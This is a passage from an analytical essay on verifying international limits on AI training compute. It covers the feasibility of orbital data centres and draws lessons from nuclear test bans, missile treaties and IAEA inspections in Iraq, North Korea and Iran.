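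SpaceX also owns a leading AI developer, formerly xAI and now SpaceXAI. A single company could therefore launch the chips, operate the satellites and train models on them. This would help a verifier, because most of the relevant launches would come from a few known sites. It would also make a US–Chinese agreement lopsided, because for some years only the United States would have cheap, large-scale access to orbit.

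### Ten megawatts in orbit

Orbit's share of the world's computing is a poor guide to whether a limit is safe, because a forbidden run might need very little of it. The site in the worked example would draw about 10 MW. Using Turyshev's weights, and treating all of that power as power for the computers:

- 10,000 kW × 34–59 kg = 340–590 tonnes
- at 150 tonnes per flight: three or four Starship launches
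- at $1,500 per kg: about $510–885 million for the launches

Forethought's figure of 145 launches for half a gigawatt gives a similar result, about three launches for 10 MW. New Glenn could lift the same weight in 8 to 14 flights, so a data centre of this size would depend much less on SpaceX.

At Forethought's prices, the computing hardware for 10 MW would cost about $256 million. Launching it today would cost two to three and a half times as much, which no business would pay if it could build on the ground instead. A government might, if it believed the model would give it a decisive advantage. The opponents that Scher and Thiergart assume, with billions to spend on cheating, could afford the launch. They would have trouble hiding it, however, because Turyshev's figures imply that a cluster this size would need about 56,000 square metres of solar panels, roughly the area of eight football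 pitches.

### Heat, radiation and dead chips

If cost would not stop a determined state, engineering still might. People often assume that cooling is the fatal problem, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can lose it only by radiation. The power that a surface radiates is

P = εσAT⁴

where A is its area, T its absolute temperature, σ a physical constant and ε a measure of how well the material radiates. Because temperature enters to the fourth power, a slightly warmer radiator can be much smaller. Turyshev calculates that going from 350 to 385 kelvin, or about 77 to 112°C, would cut the area by nearly a third. The chips limit how far engineers can take this, since modern ones slow down at about 85°C.

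The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought thinks lightweight carbon-fibre panels could shed 175–360, which would make cooling only 2–5% of the total cost. Nobody has flown radiators that good at the necessary scale. If engineers could not improve on the space station's, the extra cost at $250 per kilogram would be more than $8 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on the ground.

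Results from orbit are less encouraging than the calculations, though they come from much smaller computers. On the Chinese satellite BUPT-1, Li and colleagues found that heat and available energy limited how much of the onboard computer they could use. Overheating also interrupted a model analysing images and text, so they had to find ways to save its work and resume later. A long training run would have the same problem on many satellites at once.

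Failed chips are a more lasting problem. On the ground, a technician replaces the broken part and the training run continues from its last saved copy. In orbit, the chip isn't replaced, and the share of the solar panels and radiators that served it goes unused. Forethought bases its estimate of the loss on a cluster of 16,384 H100s in which Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At a failure rate of 9% a year, an orbital data centre would lose 38% of its computing power over five years.

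Turyshev measures the damage differently, by asking how much the loss of whole satellites would raise the cost of the computing they deliver. If satellites fail at a rate of λ per year over a mission of T years, the cost rises by a factor of

λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

With a failure rate (λ) of 0.1 a year and a lifetime (T) of five years, the factor is 1.27. It rises to 1.93 if the satellites also fall behind newer chips on Earth by 20% a year. Obsolescence may therefore cost an orbital operator more than breakdowns do.

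Neither penalty would do much to prevent a single forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 chips that loses 9% a year would lose only about 70 in the 29 days needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator who wanted one model, rather than five years of profitable service, could ignore most of the maintenance problem.

Radiation also does most of its permanent damage over years. Google exposed its Trillium TPU to a proton beam and saw the first memory irregularities after an absorbed dose of 2 krad, but no permanent faults up to 15 krad. Forethought expects a well-shielded chip at 550 km to absorb about 0.75 krad in five years. Turyshev uses about 5 krad for thinner shielding at 600 km, which is above the dose at which the memory irregularities appeared. Damage comes sooner in higher orbits, and Forethought expects chips at 800 km and above to deteriorate within one or two years, even behind shielding.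 The FCC has authorised Starmind satellites at altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

Radiation can also flip individual bits in memory. This matters more in training, because a corrupted number can affect later steps, whereas an operator running a finished model can reload it. Forethought expects standard error correction to handle the problem, but cautions that there is little data.

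### Why the links between satellites matter

Communication is a more serious obstacle to training. Satellites that answer users' questions can work independently, but those training one model together would need to exchange as much data as groups of chips on the ground do, and the slowest link would hold up the rest. The following figures, converted to gigabytes per second, compare those needs with what links between satellites can carry:

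| Use or link | Gigabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Answering questions, per group of chips (Scher and Thiergart) | 0.000085 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B, per group of 128 chips (Scher and Thiergart) | 131 |
| Commercial laser link between satellites (Forethought) | about 0.1–12.5 |
| Link proposed for Suncatcher, per pair of transceivers (Forethought) | about 125–250 |

The best commercial link thus carries about a tenth of what one group of chips needed in Llama's training. Suncatcher's links would be fast enough for one group, and Google wants its satellites to fly so close together in order to reach that speed. Forethought points out that matching a data centre on the ground would take many such links working at once, while the satellites held formation and kept their lasers aimed at each other. SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would connect to Starlink's "petabit" laser network, according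 to a public notice (FCC, 2026). A petabit is a million gigabits, but the figure probably describes the whole network, not the connection between any two satellites.

Training also needs reliable connections, not just fast ones. Li and colleagues stress that existing training methods assume connections that are always on and lose no data, whereas satellites move in and out of contact. They conclude that an orbital network cannot provide what these methods need.

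Turyshev, by contrast, lists long training runs among the jobs best suited to orbit. He is considering traffic between satellites and the ground, which is modest if the operator loads the training data in advance. If training in orbit became possible, getting the finished model to the ground would be easy. A ground link with a peak speed of 100 gigabits per second might average only 7–14, because the satellite is often out of sight of a ground station or cloud blocks the signal. At an average of 10, a model of 810 GB, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, would reach the ground in about 11 minutes.

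Forethought concludes that orbital data centres will probably only run models, not train them, at least early on. Starcloud's long-term design would avoid this limit by docking modules of about 40 MW each to a single structure, so that cables could connect the chips. One module would have four times the power of the site in the worked example, but nobody has yet assembled anything like this design in space.

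Better training methods could weaken the constraint sooner. With the 10,000-fold reduction in communication that Scher and Thiergart allow for, Llama's training would need only about 0.013 gigabytes per second, which even today's slowest commercial links could carry. They had data centres on the ground in mind, and the interruptions that Li and colleagues describe would remain. Still, a verifier who counted on slow links to prevent training in orbit would be relying on a limit that researchers are trying to remove for ordinary commercial reasons.

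## Treaties monitored from a distance

States have decades of experience monitoring arms control treaties from outside each other's territory. They use their own satellites, sensors and other systems, known as national technical means. Rivals would watch each other this way even without a treaty, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to obstruct each other's monitoring.

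SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, allows each party to monitor the other with its "national technical means", such as satellites, in keeping with international law (reprinted in The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Neither party may interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal things in ways that impede verification, though neither has to change its current construction practices. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year, which limited defences against missiles, contains a similar promise. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of explicitly accepting this kind of monitoring.

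A clause like this in an AI agreement would protect the satellites that photograph a closed site. The satellites probably still could not see the chips, because a data centre's roof is there for ordinary reasons and so is not deliberate concealment.

### The 1963 test ban

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations in Geneva on banning all nuclear tests. The obstacle was underground testing. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to settle doubtful cases.

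In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered Moscow a choice of two drafts, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency: a ban on all tests with on-site inspections, or a ban without inspections that left underground tests legal. Moscow would accept at most two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted more, according to the Arms Control Association. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew that offer but agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. The three governments signed the treaty a month later.

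The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it has no verification system of its own because the parties agreed that their existing systems were good enough. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains why this was reasonable. Satellites can detect the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere, and sensors installed to track submarines would pick up an explosion at sea because water carries sound well.

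The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, which was a major gain for public health, but they did not test less. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty also forbids any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and the main disputes over compliance arose because each superpower accused the other of letting debris escape from underground tests.

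The parties to the 1963 treaty made it verifiable by leaving out underground tests, which they could not check. An AI agreement could similarly cover only data centres large enough for satellites to find. Its value would depend on how much dangerous training could take place at smaller sites, just as the value of the 1963 treaty depended on how much the superpowers could learn from testing underground.

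### A limit of 150 kilotons

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT), about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, so verification did not determine which limit the Threshold Test Ban Treaty set. The director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. The Defense Secretary then insisted on at least 150, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. The two sides also agreed that the limit would not apply until 1976. Between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above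 150 kilotons and the United States at least 13, according to Ifft, who was deputy head of the American negotiating team, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

To estimate a yield, seismologists began with P waves, the fast compression waves that usually reach a station first. They calculated a magnitude from each station's recording and averaged the results:

magnitude = log(A ÷ T) + C

Here A is the largest amplitude in the first few seconds, T is the length of one cycle of the wave, and C corrects for distance. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, using

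magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants a and b came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the yields were known. The bias correction was necessary because the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, whereas the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb would therefore look larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

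Even with a correction, the estimates were uncertain by what seismologists called a factor of 2. This meant that, in 95 cases out of 100, the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment gives these ranges for an explosion measured at 150 kilotons:

| Factor of uncertainty | 95% range (kilotons) | 50% range (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75–300 | 118–191 |
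| 1.5 | 100–225 | 130–173 |
| 1.3 | 115–195 | 138–164 |

Seismologists could narrow the range by combining estimates from P waves with estimates from other kinds of seismic wave, because the random errors in each were independent. Combining three methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Averaging could not remove an error in the bias correction, because that error pushed every estimate in the same direction. The Americans needed to know the true yields of some Soviet explosions to remove it.

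### How the error became an accusation

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction made legal tests near the limit more likely to look like violations, and throughout the 1980s US administrations accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

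The Office of Technology Assessment found little support for the charge that Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, depending on the method, but about as many American tests did when measured the same way. Some estimates will exceed the limit even if no test does. If a state conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, a system with a factor-of-2 uncertainty would have a 92% chance of measuring at least one of them at 225 kilotons or more.

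The measurement error also gave a cheating state little protection. Defense Department witnesses told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, but the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would register at 150 or less was under 1 in 40. The chance that three in a row would all register that low was about 1 in 64,000. A state planning to cheat also had to consider that the error might make its tests look larger than they were.

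Ifft is more cautious about Soviet behaviour and writes that it is still unknown whether the Soviet Union exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose. The two judgements are compatible, because the pattern of estimates is good evidence against a sustained programme of illegal tests but cannot rule out one or two. The negotiators had foreseen this difficulty and agreed to treat "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" as grounds for consultation, not as violations.

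The treaty also provided a remedy for the bias, an exchange of geological data and the yields of past tests once both sides had ratified it. But the US Senate did not approve ratification, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The parties therefore observed the limit for 14 years without a ratified treaty, and for the first 12 they lacked the data that would have settled much of the argument.

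Van der Vink and Paine blame politics more than seismology. They argue that officials who opposed further restrictions on testing exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban, and that the institutions judging verification had an interest in the answer. Neither author was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986. But they cite a former Defense Department official, who wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw the limitations of the administration's preferred monitoring method as virtues.

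### Measuring at the test site

That method was CORRTEX, which required foreigners at the test site. Technicians drilled a second hole about ten metres from the one containing the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. The larger the explosion, the faster the shock wave travelled. The Reagan administration expected an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. An error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

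In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, a Soviet team measured an American nuclear test in Nevada in August, and an American team measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155–163 kilotons, though the US government insisted that the yield was below 150. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, Soviet seismic stations measured the same test at 140. Both results were within the stated errors, so the experiment did not prove either method wrong, but it showed that an instrument close to the bomb could also produce an apparent violation.

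New verification rules followed, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. Each side had to announce its tests in advance. The other side could use the cable method on any explosion above 50 kilotons, send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons, and record specified tests at three seismic stations in the testing country. The Soviet Union and then Russia monitored two American tests under these rules. The United States never monitored a Soviet test under them, because the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991.

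Access to the test site may have improved confidence more than accuracy. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet site had been calibrated. One or two measurements at the site could confirm the yields needed for calibration, and stations elsewhere could then do most of the monitoring. CORRTEX also could not detect unannounced tests.

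### Kilotons and FLOP

The 1974 treaty and a compute threshold both set a numerical limit on a quantity that the verifier has to infer. The verifier has to decide how far an estimate must exceed the limit before it supports an accusation.

Estimates of training compute can be biased in the same way. Suppose a verifier knows that the 10,000 chips in the worked example spent 29 days on one training run, and assumes 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s for each. It will estimate a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator's software is better and each chip delivers 5×10¹⁴, the total is 1.25×10²⁵. The verifier would repeat this error for every run at that site, just as the Americans repeated theirs for every test in Kazakhstan. Calibration would help, but unlike calibration for a test site, where the rock stays the same, it would go out of date as operators replaced their chips and improved their software.

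A more important difference is that a verifier may not know that a training run has taken place, even at a site it knows about. When seismologists misjudge an explosion's yield by a factor of 2, they have already detected and located the explosion.

A nuclear explosion also releases its energy in less than a microsecond, whereas a training run accumulates FLOP over weeks. Separate periods of training on the same model add up, unlike two 100-kiloton tests, which do not amount to one 200-kiloton test. Measuring a site's total activity cannot show which computations belong to which model.

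An AI agreement could rely less than the test ban did on catching repeated violations. Weapons programmes involved many tests, so a state that regularly exceeded the limit would almost certainly have produced some suspicious measurements. A developer may need only one successful training run, so the 1 in 64,000 chance of three violations all going undetected is little reassurance.

The negotiators faced a problem similar to telling AI training from other uses of chips. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for excavation and other civilian projects, and a seismograph cannot show what an explosion is for. The parties therefore classified explosions by place, counting any at a declared weapons site as a weapons test and any elsewhere as peaceful. This worked because individual explosions of both kinds had the same limit of 150 kilotons, so neither side could benefit from mislabeling one.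 If a limit applied only to AI training, the label would determine whether a computation above the limit was legal.

### Counting launchers and listening to missiles

In the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the superpowers chose to limit launchers for offensive missiles, such as underground silos and submarine missile tubes, which satellites could count. Silos are large and fixed and take a long time to build. Spare missiles are easier to hide, so a limit on the missiles themselves would have been much harder to check from above.

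Counting launchers was not enough to verify SALT II, signed in 1979. The treaty defined an intercontinental missile as one that could travel more than 5,500 km, and each side could learn the range of the other's missiles from flight tests but not from photographs of silos. During a test, the missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to its engineers, and the other side can listen. The other side learns much less if the telemetry is encrypted, so SALT II prohibited encryption that impeded verification. The two sides could still disagree about which data verification required.

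START I, signed in 1991, had a stricter rule that required the parties to broadcast telemetry without encryption, with limited exceptions. They also had to exchange recordings of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes. Each side therefore no longer had to rely only on the signals it could intercept.

Monitoring by telemetry depends on continuing cooperation. During the negotiations on New START, which also provided for inspections, Russia objected to sharing telemetry. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the US State Department said it would not provide telemetry unilaterally, Inside Defense reported. Seismic waves from a nuclear test, by contrast, reach foreign stations regardless of relations between the governments.

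Training also produces detailed records, including logs of how long the chips ran and how the model improved. But a missile in flight has to send its data to its makers by radio, while an operator training a model can keep its records inside the building. A treaty would therefore have to require operators to report their records, because banning encryption and letting the other side listen would not be enough. The verifier would also need a way to know that the reports were complete and true.

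### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

National technical means clearly succeeded in detecting a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required each party to build early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited.

An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Its two ten-storey buildings stood almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's north-eastern border. The US government called the radar a treaty violation, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

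Soviet officials knew that this defence was weak. In a note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, they conceded that the radar breached the treaty because its antenna faced the country's interior. By the following year the public could examine some of the evidence in a commercial satellite picture printed by *Jane's Defence Weekly*. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was "an open violation of ABM", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

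The satellite images could not show what the radar was for, but this was largely unnecessary because the treaty's rule concerned location and direction, both of which are visible from above. Detection was slow, however. American analysts missed several years of construction on a very large structure, and the Soviet admission took another six years. The Americans still had some time to respond, because they expected the radar to become operational only in 1987. If a satellite found an undeclared data centre equally late, the site might already have completed many training runs.

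### A sensor network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation, the CTBTO (2026), had nevertheless certified 307 of the monitoring network's 337 planned facilities by February 2026. These facilities detect waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and test the air for radioactive material.

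North Korea, which has not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, conducted all six nuclear tests detected this century, and the treaty's monitoring network recorded every one. The first, in 2006, had a yield of only about 0.6 kilotons. The stations registered the second at 00:54 GMT in 2009. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, needed no help from North Korea to estimate the test's location, size and depth, and its *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* records that it sent governments the first estimate 90 minutes later.

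These results are strong evidence that the network is sensitive, but weaker evidence that it could prove a test that a government denied, because North Korea announced all six of its tests. The CTBTO says the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. It may perform worse against a state that is trying to hide a test. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic networks could identify explosions below 1 kiloton if nobody disguised them. Allowing for determined cheating, virtually all experts agreed that monitoring would work well down to 10 kilotons.

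A dispute in early 2026 concerned two tremors below the network's limit, which its stations had detected 12 seconds apart in western China on 22 June 2020. In February 2026 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said they were far too small for anyone to determine the cause with confidence from the stations' data alone. Even the best remote monitoring system therefore needs physical access to resolve the smallest events. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force.

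### Whether training has the same properties

Underground nuclear tests are verifiable from outside mainly because they emit a distinctive signal that the tester cannot keep within its borders. Data centres draw power and give off heat, which could help a verifier establish that a closed site is running and roughly how many chips it could support. But no known signal from a data centre identifies a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP the way a seismic wave identifies a large explosion. Similarly, a verifier could estimate how much power a data centre in orbit had from the area of its solar panels, but could not tell from this what its chips were computing.

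Satellites could monitor treaty limits on missile launchers and radars because both are large and slow to build, and negotiators wrote the rules about features that satellites could see. Data centres are also large and slow to build, at least above about 10 MW, but training runs are neither. Satellites could therefore give months of warning that a state was building the capacity to break a limit on training, but no warning that it had begun to do so.

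The AI proposals closest to SALT would cap the speed of a cluster, which, like SALT, restricts capacity instead of use. A verifier outside the building could estimate the number of chips from the power supply and cooling equipment, though much less precisely than it could count silos. The superpowers lost little else by limiting silos, which have no civilian purpose, but a limit on data centres strict enough to rule out forbidden training would also rule out a great deal of permitted computing.

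## Treaties that relied on inspectors

Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot count the warheads on a missile or tell a vaccine plant from a germ-weapons plant. Governments that wanted to limit warheads or germ weapons therefore usually had to let inspectors in. Under several of these arrangements, the host later stopped admitting inspectors, and those cases show how much a verifier still knew without them.

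### Keeping an account

Inspection normally starts with a declaration, in which a state lists what it holds and where. If the items are missiles, inspectors can count them and check serial numbers. Nuclear material is harder to check because much of it is powder, gas or liquid. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, therefore keeps accounts much as a bank does. For each plant and period, it calculates:

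material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, about enough for a first bomb. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, ten times that amount.

Inspectors use seals and cameras between visits to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of the nuclear material. As long as the record is intact, they can rely on their earlier measurements. After a break, they have to measure everything again, and they may never learn what happened in the meantime. How often they visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The guideline for highly enriched uranium is monthly, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*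 (2026).

All of this concerns places that a state has declared. A challenge inspection is a visit to a place that another party picks because it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any party demand one anywhere on another's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse the inspection. No party has ever used this right, according to *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. One likely reason is that an accuser would be embarrassed if it found nothing, and might have revealed how it came by its suspicion.

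### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also return at short notice.

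A complete ban, like the INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, is easier to verify than a numerical limit because a single missile anywhere is a violation. The ban was harder to verify at Votkinsk, where a Soviet factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant for almost 13 years. They checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and could X-ray the missile canisters. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

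The inspectors at Votkinsk stayed out of the production halls, so they learned little about how the Soviet Union built its missiles. This makes the arrangement attractive for data centres whose operators want to protect secrets, and it is the precedent for proposals to monitor the entrances through which chips must pass. But it worked because the banned missiles were large and had to leave through the gate, whereas a banned AI model is a file that can leave through a cable or stay in the data centre.

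### The 9M729

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, though the treaty's ban on the missiles it covered remained. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then flown it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked illegal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

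Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 km and displayed its canister to journalists and foreign officers in January 2019, but a missile's range can't be determined by looking at its canister. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

Inspectors at Votkinsk would not have settled the matter, because a different company made the 9M729. American intelligence detected the missile, but Russia deployed it during five years of protest and did not remove it. A similar dispute could arise over AI training if a state ran several computations that each looked permissible and a rival suspected that they were all part of training one model.

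### Iraq's unlisted buildings

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounts and inspections. Until the 1990s, inspectors in practice went only where states had declared material. In Iraq they visited the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check reactor fuel.

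After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium by several methods. Part of the work had been done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that were not on the inspectors' list. Iraq obstructed the search even after its defeat. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying enrichment equipment away.

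The earlier inspections had established that the declared fuel was where Iraq said it was, but not that the declaration was complete, which is much harder to establish. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to help with this. States that choose to accept it report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They also let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples there.

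A register of AI chips would have the same weakness as Iraq's declaration, because it would not reveal chips that nobody had registered.

### Plutonium with a date on it

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples and dated the work. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium and so restarts the clock. If t is the number of years since then,

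americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago plutonium was separated, because it rises from about 5% after one year to 16% after three. The IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so it might have had much more than it declared. American satellite images showed two places where it might have stored the waste from this work. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

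The inspectors caught a false statement about events before their arrival because plutonium carries evidence of its history and they were able to take samples away. Nobody has shown that a chip retains comparable evidence. An operator can delete the records of a training run, and an inspector who reached the chips a year later could not work out from the hardware how many FLOP they had performed.

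The discovery did not stop the weapons programme. A deal with the United States froze the reactor in 1994, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

### Iran removes the cameras

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted closer monitoring than ordinary safeguards agreements require, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring measures.

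A compromise kept the IAEA's cameras in Iran running for another 16 months. Inspectors could service them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, and the agency would see them only if Iran returned to the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data, and the agency could not install new cameras there until December. In June 2022 Iran had the remaining equipment removed, including 27 cameras and a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) estimated that the agency might be able to bridge a monitoring gap of three to four weeks at most. After that, it would need much stricter inspections to check Iran's declarations.

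Even a gap that short could hide almost all of the 29-day run in the worked example. With ten times as many chips, the run would take under three days.

By June 2026, IAEA inspectors had been unable to enter Iran's centrifuge workshops for more than five years. The agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its director general, Rafael Grossi.

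### Iran since the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities at several places. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. It estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% considered weapons-grade. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

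Inspectors later returned for a time. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo, and that November the IAEA (2025) told its board that it had inspected many of the undamaged facilities. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the next day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. Since then inspectors have reached only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power plant, which they visited in June and September.

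For the rest, the agency has had to watch from outside. In February 2026 it told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show whether the uranium was still inside. Grossi's June report relies on satellite images to describe damage to buildings, but it does not give the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. This is probably the closest existing parallel to a closed data centre, because the verifier knows where the site is and has good images of it, but most needs to know what is underground.

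Inspectors know even less about another facility in Isfahan, an enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

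Diplomatic pressure has had little effect. In a resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the board regretted that Iran had done nothing for a year to remedy the breach. The resolution, which has the same title as Grossi's report, passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, and left a fuller report to the Security Council for later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany again accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

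Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, but will resume full cooperation when conditions allow. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, also wants the IAEA to condemn the earlier strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and has asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential.

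Western governments regard these as excuses, and Grossi has said that no technical obstacle prevents a return. But the fear of attack would be a serious obstacle to AI verification, because a list of a country's most important data centres, with their locations and power supplies, would help anyone planning to bomb them.

### New START without its inspectors

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and capped the number of missiles and bombers that carried them. One missile may carry several warheads, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year to check the other's declarations. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Because the host did not know which missile they would choose, it had a reason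 to declare all of them correctly.

The United States and Russia had conducted 328 inspections under New START by March 2020, when they paused inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Inspections never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. It promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits until the treaty expired, according to BusinessDay.

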